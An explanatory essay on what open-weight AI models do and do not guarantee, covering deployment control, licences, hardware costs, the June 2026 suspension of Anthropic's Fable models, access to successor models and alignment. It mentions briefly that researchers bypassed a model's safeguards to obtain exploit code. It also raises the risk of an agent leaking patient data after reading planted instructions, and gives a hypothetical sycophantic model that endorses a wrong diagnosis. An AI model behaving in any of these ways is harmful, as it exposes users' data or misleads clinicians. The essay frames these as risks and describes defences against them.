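# What open weights guarantee and what they do not: deployment, future models and alignment

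## Open weights and the three questions asked of them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds, and they come as a very large file. Well-known examples include Qwen and DeepSeek from China, Llama from the United States and Mistral's models from France. A closed model, such as Claude from the US company Anthropic, runs only on machines that the developer or its partners control, and customers use it over the internet.

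Much of the appeal of open weights is independence. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes them as the only arrangement under which an AI really belongs to the person using it. Owning the weights file settles a good deal, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner can get a better model later or that the current one behaves as the owner would want.

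In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and in July more than a hundred companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anyone who relied on a model in another country had a new reason to ask what a downloaded model would guarantee.

### How developers make a model and how people run it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text. After errors, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with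 guidance from over 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge and continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into something people can use. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for outputs that human raters prefer, and reward it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. This takes far less computing power than pre-training, and it shapes much of the model's manner, including what it refuses, how it hedges and how readily it agrees. Post-training adjusts the same weights that pre-training produced, so a finished model has no file of values, separate from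 its knowledge, that someone could open and read.

Apertus, a Swiss model family from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, gives a sense of scale. Its developers pre-trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, for which they trained the larger model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens, now including images and audio, before several rounds of post-training. That model has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary external drive.

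Running a finished model is called inference. Software converts the user's text into tokens, and the model's layers use them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of this changes the weights, so a copy neither wears out nor improves with use.

The file is also only part of the product most people know. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests or answers. A person who downloads the weights gets the model, but gets these filters only if the developer publishes them too.

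### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of release, from models that no outsider can access to models released in full with no restrictions on use. Most of the debate concerns three broad positions on that scale.

The developer of a closed model gives outsiders the model's answers but keeps the weights, training data and training code private. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) on the developer's servers. Anthropic's Claude Fable is a current example of a closed model, and the most capable models are generally closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows closed models in the top four places of a widely used capability index at the start of September 2026, with open models in the next four.

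An open-weight release includes the model's weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one such release on 29 October. Mistral had put the weights on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, for others to download. ("Parameters" is a near-synonym for weights.) Such releases usually come with a licence and the means to run the model. They usually lack the training data, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and the intermediate versions saved during training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, lists these omissions in its comparison of open-weight and open-source releases.

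In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares releasing a model's weights without its training data to handing over a cake without the recipe. The recipient can add icing but cannot change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data cannot test the idea. A regulator cannot search the data for bias, and a scientist cannot check whether it contained the answers to a test. Marcus is right that recipients cannot change the training data, but he slightly undervalues the further training they can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do more post-training, which Bengio and colleagues say accounts for a growing share of recent gains in capability.

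For the most open position there is a formal standard. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, users must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms real, the developer must supply three things:

- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

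The last item does not include the data themselves. The answers to common questions in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explain that requiring the data would exclude fields such as medicine, where the law may allow training on patient records but forbid sharing them. The developer of a fully open model goes beyond this minimum and publishes the data along with the weights, code and recipe, so that others could rebuild the model.

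Apertus 1.5 is a current borderline case. Its makers released the weights, intermediate versions, training code and data preparation code, and every dataset they used is open to download. They also published a charter of the principles meant to guide the model's behaviour. But users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's freedom to use a system "without having to ask for permission". NVIDIA's Nemotron models are also disputed. Marcus counts them as truly open source, but Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the fully open OLMo models, places them partway along the spectrum in the lecture *Open Language Models* because NVIDIA releases much of the data but not all.

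Few prominent models are fully open, and those that are tend to be less capable. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the Initiative asks for. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, has a ratio that looks better, with 14 open-source or reproducible entries and 27 open-weight ones, but its authors chose which entries to include, so the figures don't represent the whole field. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones. The newest fully open models are also often small. The largest in the suite that the nonprofit institute Ai2 presented on 30 November, in *Introducing Olmicro*, has 2.7 billion weights, compared with a trillion for Mistral's model.

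### A health ministry and the meaning of a guarantee

A health ministry in a country with no leading AI developer might download a large open-weight model from a foreign developer and run it in its own data centre to summarise patient records, draft referral letters and answer clinicians' questions about treatment guidelines. The ministry would be the model's holder, because it has a copy of the weights, and also its host, because it runs the model on its machines for others. If it rented machines from a cloud company instead, that company would be the host and would have some power over whether the model ran.

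A download alone does not give the ministry a working service. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a model from access to it, which also takes hardware, money and skill. Its figures, from early 2025, allow a rough estimate for a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model needs 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory to hold the weights and about a fifth more to run. A single running copy therefore needs nine NVIDIA H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes and cost roughly $32,000 each. The total is about $288,000 before servers, electricity and staff, which a ministry can afford but a rural clinic probably cannot.

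What the ministry has secured for its money depends on which benefits are guaranteed, meaning that they follow from lawfully holding the weights, whatever the developer later decides. A benefit is guaranteed if the ministry would still have it even if the developer went bankrupt, changed its strategy, or was ordered by its own government to stop dealing with foreigners.

The ability to keep running the same model passes the test, because nobody can recall weights after their release. Bengio and colleagues stress this mainly as a danger, since a harmful model also stays in circulation, but it protects the ministry too. Access to a corrected version of the model fails the test. If the developer discovers that the model misreads certain dosages, the ministry gets the repaired weights only if the developer chooses to publish them. The word "lawfully" also matters, because some open-weight licences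 carry conditions.

The test separates the file on the ministry's disks, which does not depend on developers' future decisions, from future releases, which the ministry can only forecast. One could object that this is too strict, since most of what institutions rely on depends on somebody's continued willingness, and a developer with ten open releases will probably make an eleventh. Nor does the ministry have to depend on one developer. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a June 2026 explainer, counts six major developers of open-weight models in three countries and argues that no single departure could destabilise the field. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) contends that open releases are not inevitable, because training keeps getting more expensive and the releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves. Both may be right. A wide field of suppliers makes future releases more likely, and the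 ministry may sensibly plan on them. But if a looser test treated those releases like the file it already has, the ministry would discover the difference only when a developer changed its mind.

### Three questions with separate answers

*Who controls how this model runs?* This question is about deployment control, the power to decide where a model runs, which version runs, on what data, for whom and for how long. The ministry largely holds that power in its own data centre. It can keep patient records inside the building and continue using a version for years after the developer has lost interest in it.

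*Who can get the next one?* Continued access means being able to obtain later and better models. It matters because the ministry's model is probably behind the frontier, the most capable models of the moment, on the day it arrives. The ministry's copy then stays the same while the frontier advances. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

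*Does this model behave as it should?* Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the intentions and values it is meant to follow, so the answer depends on whose intentions and values those are. If a developer trains a model to avoid all advice on abortion, a model that steers every such question elsewhere is well aligned by the developer's standard but not by that of a ministry that provides abortions. A published statement of values lets the ministry read what the developer was aiming for, but it doesn't show whether training achieved it. For example, both released Apertus models come with the charter, but only the smaller one went through the training stage that Xu and colleagues call charter alignment. Openness doesn't imply good behaviour either. The Open Source Initiative says that its definition does not require safety or ethics.

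A model can behave well and remain outside its user's control. Suppose a hospital relies on a closed model that follows the hospital's instructions and admits uncertainty. The provider can still retire that model. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes an ordinary case from June 2026, separate from the government's intervention that month, in which Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service and every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Unlike the ministry, the hospital may get the provider's next model on the day of release because it is a paying customer, but it has no power to keep the current one.

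The reverse case is less familiar. Suppose the developer of the ministry's model rewarded answers that human raters liked, and the raters liked being agreed with. A tired doctor types in a wrong diagnosis and asks for a treatment plan, and the model supplies one without objection. The ministry has chosen the servers, locked the version and cut the internet connection. These measures all work as intended, but they don't correct the fault, which was already in the weights when the ministry downloaded them. Locking the version even preserves it. Control does let the ministry retrain the model, but someone has to notice the problem first, and the retraining has to succeed.

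Closed models can have the same fault. *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, including the big companies. But the provider of a closed model can correct the one version that all its customers use, whereas the ministry must find and repair the flaw in its own copy, or wait for a new release and install it.

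## What a holder of the weights controls, and on what conditions

No vendor can take back model weights that a government already has, as Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. But Grogan goes too far in concluding that the government therefore commands the capability on its own terms. A health ministry with a copy of a model still needs chips to run it, a licence that covers its use and a legal system that allows that use to continue. The ministry can lose any of these and still have an intact copy of the model.

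### The elements of deployment control

Deployment control means deciding where to run a model, how to handle the data it processes, which version to use, how to modify it and how long to keep using it. Having a copy of the weights protects all five from the developer's later decisions, though for somewhat different reasons.

The simplest thing the ministry controls is where the model runs. It can copy the file to any machine with enough memory, including one in a locked room with no internet connection. With a closed service, the provider chooses the machines. The provider may offer a data centre in the ministry's own country, which can satisfy a data protection law, but it still operates that data centre and remains subject to its own government's orders.

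If the ministry runs the model itself, it controls where patient records are processed, and they never have to leave its network. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, lists this first among the advantages of running a model locally, because some data are too sensitive to send to a developer at all. The usual alternative is a zero-retention contract, in which the provider of a closed model promises to process each request without storing it. The promise is legally binding, but the records still travel to the provider's machines, and the ministry cannot verify that they are not stored there.

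The provider can also stop offering those terms. With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy has real downsides with customers. A hospital whose rules required zero retention would have had to relax them or do without the model.

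The version is secure because a file on a disk changes only when somebody overwrites it. The ministry can test a model on a thousand old referral letters, approve it, and know that its clinicians will have the same model next year. It can confirm this with a checksum, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly change if any part of the file changes. The provider of a closed service can change the filters, hidden instructions or software around a model without changing the model's name, and customers may notice only that the answers are different.

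Modifying a model requires its weights. A holder can fine-tune them or quantise them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper machines, usually with some loss of accuracy. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model on the provider's servers cannot take the fine-tuned model elsewhere, and it stops working when the provider retires the base model.

The ministry decides when to stop using its copy, but its machines will wear out and the software that loads the weights keeps changing. In its launch post for Kimi K3, a very large model, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described code it had contributed to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, because K3's design caused problems for a standard way of avoiding repeated work (Kimi, 2026). A holder who wants K3 to run in 2031 should therefore archive the software that runs it today along with the weights.

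Some developers of closed models will install a model on a customer's own machines. The customer then controls where the model runs and most of what happens to its data, and may also be able to postpone updates. But the developer would normally supply the weights in a sealed form that the customer cannot inspect or retrain, and the right to run them ends with the contract. The model could stop working sooner if the software needs a new authorisation key every month, since a government order might prevent the developer from issuing one. A ministry negotiating such a deal should ask whether the installation would still work a year after its last contact with the developer. If it would, the ministry has much of the practical security of an open-weight model for the length of the contract.

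### Can a downloaded model send data home?

A model's weights cannot secretly send a user's data to the developer, which is a common worry among people who are thinking of running a foreign model on their own machines. The weights are numbers that the inference software multiplies by other numbers, and they cannot open a network connection. Kimi K3 comes in the safetensors format, which holds arrays of numbers and descriptions of them. Unlike some older formats, safetensors does not let a file run code when someone loads it.

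The software used to run the weights can open network connections, and some of it may come from the model's developer. Moonshot AI's download page for K3 gives sample commands for Transformers, a popular software library, that include the setting `trust_remote_code=True`. This setting lets the library run program files that come with the model, and those files could in principle send data anywhere. The setting is common for models with new designs and is not evidence of wrongdoing by Moonshot, and anyone can read the files before running them. The page's commands for vLLM and SGLang, two other programs for running models, do not include the setting.

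All these commands also identify the model by its name on Hugging Face, so the software downloads the files from there. A ministry that used the commands unchanged could receive a newer version without meaning to. It would do better to download everything once, inspect it and load it from its own disk.

Tools are the harder part of the problem. Many organisations now run models as agents, using software that carries out any commands in the model's output, such as searching the web or sending an e-mail. If an agent can browse the web, the model may write a web address containing a patient's name, and the software will visit it. The model might do this by mistake, because of something in its training, or because a document it was reading contained malicious instructions. Kimi warns that K3 can make unexpected decisions for a user when a request is ambiguous, and advises users to write explicit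 limits into its instructions.

Written instructions are weak protection because they work only if the model follows them, whereas a block on outgoing connections works regardless. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study of national dependence on AI, recommends narrow login credentials for agents, separated networks, permissions that staff can revoke, and monitoring good enough to catch a runaway process. It notes that any organisation can take these measures on its own infrastructure. If the ministry blocks all outgoing traffic from the machines that run the model, the developer receives nothing, whatever the weights contain. But holding the weights does not guarantee that data stay inside the ministry if it gives the model a browser and an e-mail account.

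### What users lost in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department informed the company by letter that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's employees who were not US citizens. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

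The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exploit task with eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 series. Anyone who had already downloaded Kimi K2.7 kept the ability that had led the government to act against Fable, a closed model.

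The location of the servers made no difference to Fable's users. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who reached the models through the major cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than on the platforms. A ministry using Fable through a cloud company's data centre in its own capital would have lost it too. Customers got no notice and usually had no remedy under their contracts, and businesses that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks.

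Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the restrictions ended about three weeks after they began. Fable came back on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer for Fable to return. A hospital that had tested and approved Fable on 10 June could not assume in July that its results still held.

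No outsider held Fable's weights, so the fair comparison is with someone who held a different model. A ministry running Kimi K2.7 in its own data centre would have noticed no change on 12 June. If the US government had sent the same letter to an American developer of open-weight models, the developer would have had to stop foreign downloads and switch off its own service for foreigners, but copies already abroad would have kept running. Holders of those copies would have lost any future corrections from the developer, and might have needed legal advice before passing the files on, because the June letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports.

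This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of open weights, because the holder of K2.7 would have kept a less capable model than Fable. Fable's customers also kept access to less capable models, since Anthropic's older ones stayed online throughout. But unlike the holder of K2.7, they could have lost those models to a second letter.

Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from a single case, the June withdrawal, but they argue that governments tend to reuse an instrument once it has worked. They compare it with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and that possibility was enough for Europe and China to build their own satellite navigation systems. They also cite legal commentators who consider June the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running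 model, rather than against shipments of chips or weights. June therefore shows fairly conclusively that a sudden withdrawal can happen. It is weaker evidence of how much damage one would do, because the models had been public for only three days and returned within three weeks, so few institutions can have depended on them yet. An order that covered every Claude model would have been a far harder test.

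### The machines

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its developer stores most of them in a format that uses 4 bits for each. The minimum memory is easy to work out:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

Accelerators are the specialised chips that run AI models. One common size has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone, at 1,400 gigabytes, need at least 18 of them.

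The real file is somewhat bigger, at 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Part of the difference comes from the format, MXFP4, in which every block of 32 weights shares an extra 8-bit scaling factor, raising the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 gigabytes. The rest is probably parts of the model that the developer kept at higher precision. At 1,560 gigabytes, the count rises to 20 accelerators, with almost no room left for the text the model is working on. Adding a fifth for running the model, as in the earlier estimate for a trillion-weight model, brings the count to 24, or three ordinary servers with eight accelerators each.

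K3 contains 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights, and activates only 16 of them for each token. This saves much computation but no memory, because the choice of experts changes from token to token and all of them have to be loaded.

Kimi recommends 64 or more accelerators, far more than the minimum, because a large, closely linked group can serve many users at a lower cost per answer. It also recommends very fast connections between the chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A ministry with a few dozen users might manage with 24 chips, but each answer would be slower and cost more. With the H200 chips from the earlier estimate, at early-2025 prices, the minimum plus the same allowance would be 14 chips for about $450,000, and 64 chips would cost about $2 million. Neither figure includes servers, electricity, staff or a spare.

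An operator may also need more chips than it takes to hold the model in memory. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a set of instructions for running a 2.4-trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an example. At 8 bits per weight, the model would fit in the memory of 12 of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators. But the software must divide the model's 64 attention heads, which are parallel components, evenly among the chips. Since 64 is not divisible by 12, the operator has to use 16 chips. At 4 bits, the same model fits on a single server with eight recent B300 chips, so the number of chips needed falls as memory per chip grows and as holders accept lower precision.

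A small model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, needs only about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Alibaba says a quantised copy can run on a laptop, according to *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (eWeek, 2026). A rural clinic could own everything it needed to run this model.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from K3's hardware needs that possession of the weights is "necessary but not sufficient" for a fallback. They set out what a country without its own leading developer could realistically buy:

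| What the country buys | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own inference capacity | Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data and governance | Authority over training and operational data, and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
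| National models | Fine-tuning open-weight models for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people able to run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The first row is far above the $2 million for 64 chips because it covers a whole government's important work, and a single ministry would need only a share of it. The last row, which usually gets too little attention, is the only one with an annual cost in the tens of millions, and the machines in the first row are of little use without the people it pays for.

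They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus one open-weight fallback that ideally runs at home. The fallback should consist of locally stored weights and enough machines to run them, because a hosted copy can disappear as easily as a closed service. For critical work, staff should regularly test switching from the main service to the backup. A withdrawal like the one in June would then leave an organisation with a weaker service instead of none.

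Kimi warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if a user switches to it in the middle of a session with another model. A hospital that planned to move half-finished tasks from Claude to K3 during an outage might get poor results and would have to restart the tasks instead. The tests matter because it is much better to discover such problems in a drill than during an outage. An organisation that plans to rent machines only when it needs them will also have to compete with many others for the same machines after a sudden withdrawal.

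Political pressure can also limit access to chips, although nobody can recall weights that a ministry has already stored. If the ministry's accelerators fail, a supplier can refuse to replace them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it published rules that would have capped the computing power most other countries could import, but it withdrew them that May, before the main obligations took effect.

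### When another company runs the weights

Most users of large open-weight models will rent access from a hosting company. According to Alderson, dozens of companies host such models, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost per token. Routing services such as OpenRouter send each request to the cheapest or most available host and switch at once if one fails. Renters have some of the security of holding the weights, because if a host raises its prices or drops the model, they can use the same weights through another host. They can also choose a host that retains no data, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes.

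A host can still change its prices, keep logs, limit document length or quantise the model further to save money, and a customer who sees only the answers may not know. Alderson also grants that companies such as OpenAI offer service guarantees and binding confidentiality commitments. A hospital could easily get worse reliability and weaker promises from a cheap host of an open-weight model than from the provider of a closed one.

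The same weights do not guarantee the same service. The instructions from vLLM cover both a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of the large Qwen 3.8 model, so two hosts could follow them correctly and run the model at different precision. The 4-bit example also limits the model's context to 262,144 tokens. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, advertises a default of a million tokens for its own hosted version, along with image input and other features that the downloadable model lacks, so test results from Alibaba's service may not apply to the downloadable model.

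The software that passes messages to the model can matter as much as precision. Kimi trained K3 to receive its earlier reasoning back at each step, and warns that quality may become highly unstable if the software omits some of it. The user would then get poor results from the same weights that scored well in the developer's tests.

A ministry that rents hosting for the model should therefore test every host it is considering on the same set of its own cases, and repeat the test from time to time. The contract should fix the precision, the text limit and the software version. If the ministry uses a routing service, it should restrict the service to hosts it has tested. Otherwise, the service could automatically send referral letters to an untested host. If the ministry runs the model in-house, it controls all these settings and is responsible for getting them right.

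### What the licences allow

Licences differ more than the shared label "open-weight" suggests. The strictest terms in this group apply to its two largest models.

| Model | Licence | Main conditions | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices when passing on copies | Free |
| Kimi K2.6 | Modified MIT | Display the model's name in commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Free |
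| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 License | The same display rule, plus a separate agreement for model-hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue across 12 months | Exempt from both rules |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Qwen3.8-Max licence | A separate licence for businesses that offer model hosting or an "AI work assistant" and have over $50 million in revenue across 12 months | Exempt from the separate licence |

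Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence whose copyright grant is expressly perpetual and irrevocable. The K3 licence contains neither word, which matters less than it might seem because the ordinary MIT licence, which it resembles, also lacks them, and companies have relied on that licence for decades. The display rule for K2.6 affects only very large businesses and repeats the one Moonshot AI attached to earlier K2 models.

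K3's hosting rule applies to any business that gives others access to the model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data, once the business and its affiliates together pass the $20 million revenue threshold. Every major cloud company is far above that, so Moonshot can decide which of them may offer K3. Smaller hosts can offer it without Moonshot's consent until they pass the threshold. Customers who rent K3 therefore depend more on Moonshot's consent than customers who rent K2.6, even though both models are open-weight.

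The exemption for internal use does not cover everything the ministry does. Moonshot AI defines internal use as use that makes neither the model nor its outputs available to third parties, and a referral letter is an output that goes to a patient and perhaps to a private hospital. The ministry would probably still owe Moonshot nothing, because patients who receive letters have no control over the model's inputs and a free public health service is unlikely to count as a commercial product. If the ministry let private clinics send their own prompts to the model, the answer would be less clear, and it would be sensible to ask Moonshot in writing.

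The legal basis of all these licences is also uncertain. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, notes that it is legally unsettled whether copyright applies to weights. If it doesn't, some licence conditions may be hard to enforce, but a ministry shouldn't rely on that when building a service. In any case, new terms for K3 do not change the terms on which someone already holds K2.6.

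### When a government restricts foreign models

The K3 licence also requires users to comply with applicable laws, and in July 2026 it looked as if American law might change. RedMonk reports that less than a week after K3's launch, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, describes milder options such as limits on government purchasing and official security warnings. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get a government licence before using their technology.

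On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a trade group, sent the administration a letter on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the e-mail company Proton. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the association wanted rules based on a model's capability, its users and how they deploy it, not on whether its weights were public. It accepted stricter requirements in government and critical infrastructure for models that a company in a hostile country develops, controls or operates remotely. It opposed them for Americans who host or fine-tune public weights in the United States, unless a foreign party keeps control, remote access or a route to the data.

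That distinction is sound for control and data, for the reasons given in the discussion of phoning home. A Chinese company that operates a service receives its users' data and can switch the service off. If the same company's weights run on an isolated American server, the company can do neither. The signatories had an interest in the outcome. The letter cited a survey of Y Combinator founders in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. A much larger group of technology companies published the better-known open letter two days later.

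The government did not impose the ban in the months that followed. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by 15 October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over claims that they had trained on the outputs of American models. It was relying instead on purchasing bans, technical defences by American companies and support for domestic open-weight models.

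If a ban came, an American hospital with K3 on its servers would still have the file, and no one in Beijing or Washington could delete it remotely. But the hospital could not keep using it openly, because its auditors, insurers and lawyers would object. A hobbyist could more easily keep using it. Holding the weights protects against the developer's decisions, but it does not exempt the holder from the law of their own country.

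A US ban on American users would not normally apply to a foreign health ministry, but the ministry could still lose its supply if US-based hosts dropped the model or Hugging Face, also based in the United States, stopped distributing it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's closed models and its open-weight fallback could then both be subject to decisions in Washington. They advise planners to assume that policy can change the availability of any particular open model, and to keep lawfully obtained weights rather than count on a website to supply them later. For Kimi K3, that means storing 1.56 terabytes, preferably in two copies, along with the licence and the software. The disks are by far the cheapest part of the plan, but the ministry has to download the weights before anyone restricts access to them.

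## Why holding one model gives no claim on the next

A ministry that stores Kimi K3 on its own disks can still have it in 2031, but by then it will almost certainly want something better. Developers have published new open-weight models so regularly that the next one can seem like part of the deal. The argument that it isn't has four premises:

- Releasing a model is a single act, which is complete once the files are public.
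- The licence covers the released files and nothing that the developer makes later.
- The next model becomes public only if the developer makes a new decision to release it.
- Increasingly, the developer also needs permission from its government.

If all four hold, a lawful copy of one model gives its holder no claim on the successor. A claim here means something the ministry could enforce, or at least something that would still hold if the developer changed its mind. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, says that open weights help assure customers against lock-in to a single provider because customers can control their data, adapt the model and run it where they like. These reasons are sound, but they all concern a model the customer already has.

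### What a release and its licence promise

After publishing a model, developers often correct its files, answer users' questions and add smaller versions. They do this voluntarily, and a ministry that has downloaded the model can't demand any of it. A public promise to keep releasing models changes little, because such promises usually name no customer, model or date, so a court would struggle to treat one as a contract.

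The licence doesn't give users a claim on the next model either. Even a much stronger licence than usual, one that required users to publish any weights they modified, wouldn't stop the developer from keeping its next model private, because a copyright owner doesn't need a licence to its own work.

People who expect an open model's successors to be open too often have Linux in mind, the open-source operating system that has stayed open for more than thirty years. Thousands of contributors own the copyright in parts of Linux, and they all license their parts on terms that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code. Nobody can close the next version without replacing their work. A model normally has one owner, who can choose to keep the next version closed. In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, the OLMo researcher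 Nathan Lambert says he thinks a fully open model, with its data and code, is the closer analogue to Linux, and an open-weight model is more like one particular version of a program that someone has installed.

Software users have a second protection. When HashiCorp put its infrastructure tool Terraform under a more restrictive licence in 2023, outside programmers copied the last open version and continued it under the name OpenTofu. They could do this because most of a program's next version is the old version with edits, whereas a much better model usually needs a new pre-training run.

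### Three developers that changed course

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, but held back the full version until that November for fear of misuse. Its successor, GPT-3, came out in 2020 only as a service. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another general-purpose language model until August 2025, five years and nine months after it released the full GPT-2. The new release, gpt-oss, was a pair of models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later, OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 only as a service.

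Meta moved the other way, from open models toward closed ones. Its Llama models did more than any others to make open weights normal among Western companies, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long letter in favour of open-source AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said only that it hoped to open-source future versions. Lambert treats an open release of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, as hypothetical, and thinks it would badly slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. He also notes that many companies still use systems built on Llama 3. Those companies kept everything they had downloaded, but Meta's change of direction left them without an obvious next version.

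Alibaba's record is more mixed. In 2025 it published small and medium-sized Qwen models under open-source licences and offered its largest ones, the Max series, only as a service. With Qwen3.8 it also published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-weight model at the top of its range, but with restrictions on large hosting businesses, while the 27-billion-weight model kept the freer Apache terms. Lambert worried in an earlier Interconnects essay, *What comes next with open models*, that the departure of key staff had put the small Qwen models in doubt. Alibaba has since released the 27-billion-weight model, so the series has survived so far.

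OpenAI returned to releasing open weights and Alibaba opened its largest model, while Meta moved to a closed one. A foreign ministry would have welcomed the first two decisions, but it had no say in any of the three. Because developers have moved in both directions, a developer's last release gives a planner only weak evidence about its next.

### Why near-frontier releases lose money

Lambert expects fewer companies to release models near the frontier, and his reasons are mainly economic. He argues that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that most of those building them in 2025 acted out of "hope, principle, or generosity". Competing seriously costs billions of dollars. A company that sells access to a model through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to its servers, would give away its main product if it published the weights.

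Suppose a developer spends $500 million training an open-weight model and expects to sell a quadrillion tokens before the model is out of date. To recover the training cost, it must add 50 cents to the price of every million tokens. A rival host that downloads the same weights has no training bill, so it can charge 50 cents less and make the same profit on each sale. As the hosting market becomes more efficient, the developer recovers less of its investment.

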